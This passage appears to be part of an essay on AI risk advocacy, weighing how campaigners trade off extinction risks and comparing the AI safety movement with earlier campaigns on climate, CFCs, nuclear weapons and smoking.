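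One way to tell someone who weighs outcomes from someone who holds a sacred value is to ask about absurdly small risks. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a delay that cut the risk by one in a trillion would save only 10,000 lives on average, and the person weighing outcomes would give it up. But many of Baron and Leshner's participants accepted tiny risks to things they had said they would never trade, so the answers might not be very informative.

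A better question would compare two risks of extinction. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year cut the risk of extinction from AI by 0.05 percentage points, but carried a 0.1% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic that a safe AI would have prevented. The delay would raise the total risk, so someone weighing the risks would reject it however many future people they counted, while someone with a rule against building dangerous AI would still want it. Nobody seems to have asked AI risk advocates this question.

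Some of the people most pessimistic about AI may be weighing costs and benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Advocates don't need astronomical numbers. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that one prominent argument from future generations would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that democratic governments can't base policy on that. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. But weighing risks against benefits doesn't always favour caution. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

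### Whether climate is the right comparison

Someone who wants to discredit AI campaigners can choose which earlier movement to compare them with. Suppose there have been five similar campaigns, and each had a 30% chance of badly misjudging a remedy. The chance that at least one of them did so is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Finding one such movement is therefore weak evidence about another. A critic could have made the comparison look even worse by choosing the European campaign against genetically modified crops, since scientific reviews have found approved GM crops as safe to eat as conventional ones.

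AI campaigners could choose more flattering comparisons, such as the campaign against CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this, campaigners demanded bans, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. The campaigners were right about the danger and the remedy. Few companies made the gases, just as few make advanced AI. But the manufacturers could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer.

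*To Address AI Risks* suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model than climate policy, because safe AI is unlikely to be cheaper than unsafe AI. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, partly through treaties with inspections, though campaigners who demanded abolition didn't get it. For AI, this may mean that governments can limit a technology they all want, but only if they can check that the others are complying.

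Anti-smoking campaigners were right that smoking kills and that tobacco companies were lying about it, so they had good reason to distrust the industry. But many of them later opposed e-cigarettes, although trials have found that e-cigarettes help people quit and England's public health agency judged them far less harmful than smoking. The opponents had reasonable worries about teenagers and long-term effects, but their opposition still looks a lot like environmentalists' rejection of nuclear power, in that a movement refused a partial remedy it associated with an old enemy. Tobacco is therefore a less flattering comparison than it first appears, and using it instead of climate would not answer the argument.

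There are also honest reasons to choose the climate movement as the comparison. AI campaigners study it, and some of them came from it. But in the United States, the comparison may put Republicans off before they have heard what AI campaigners want. A fairer method would be to define what makes a campaign similar, list every campaign that qualifies, and only then check how often the campaigners misjudged a remedy.
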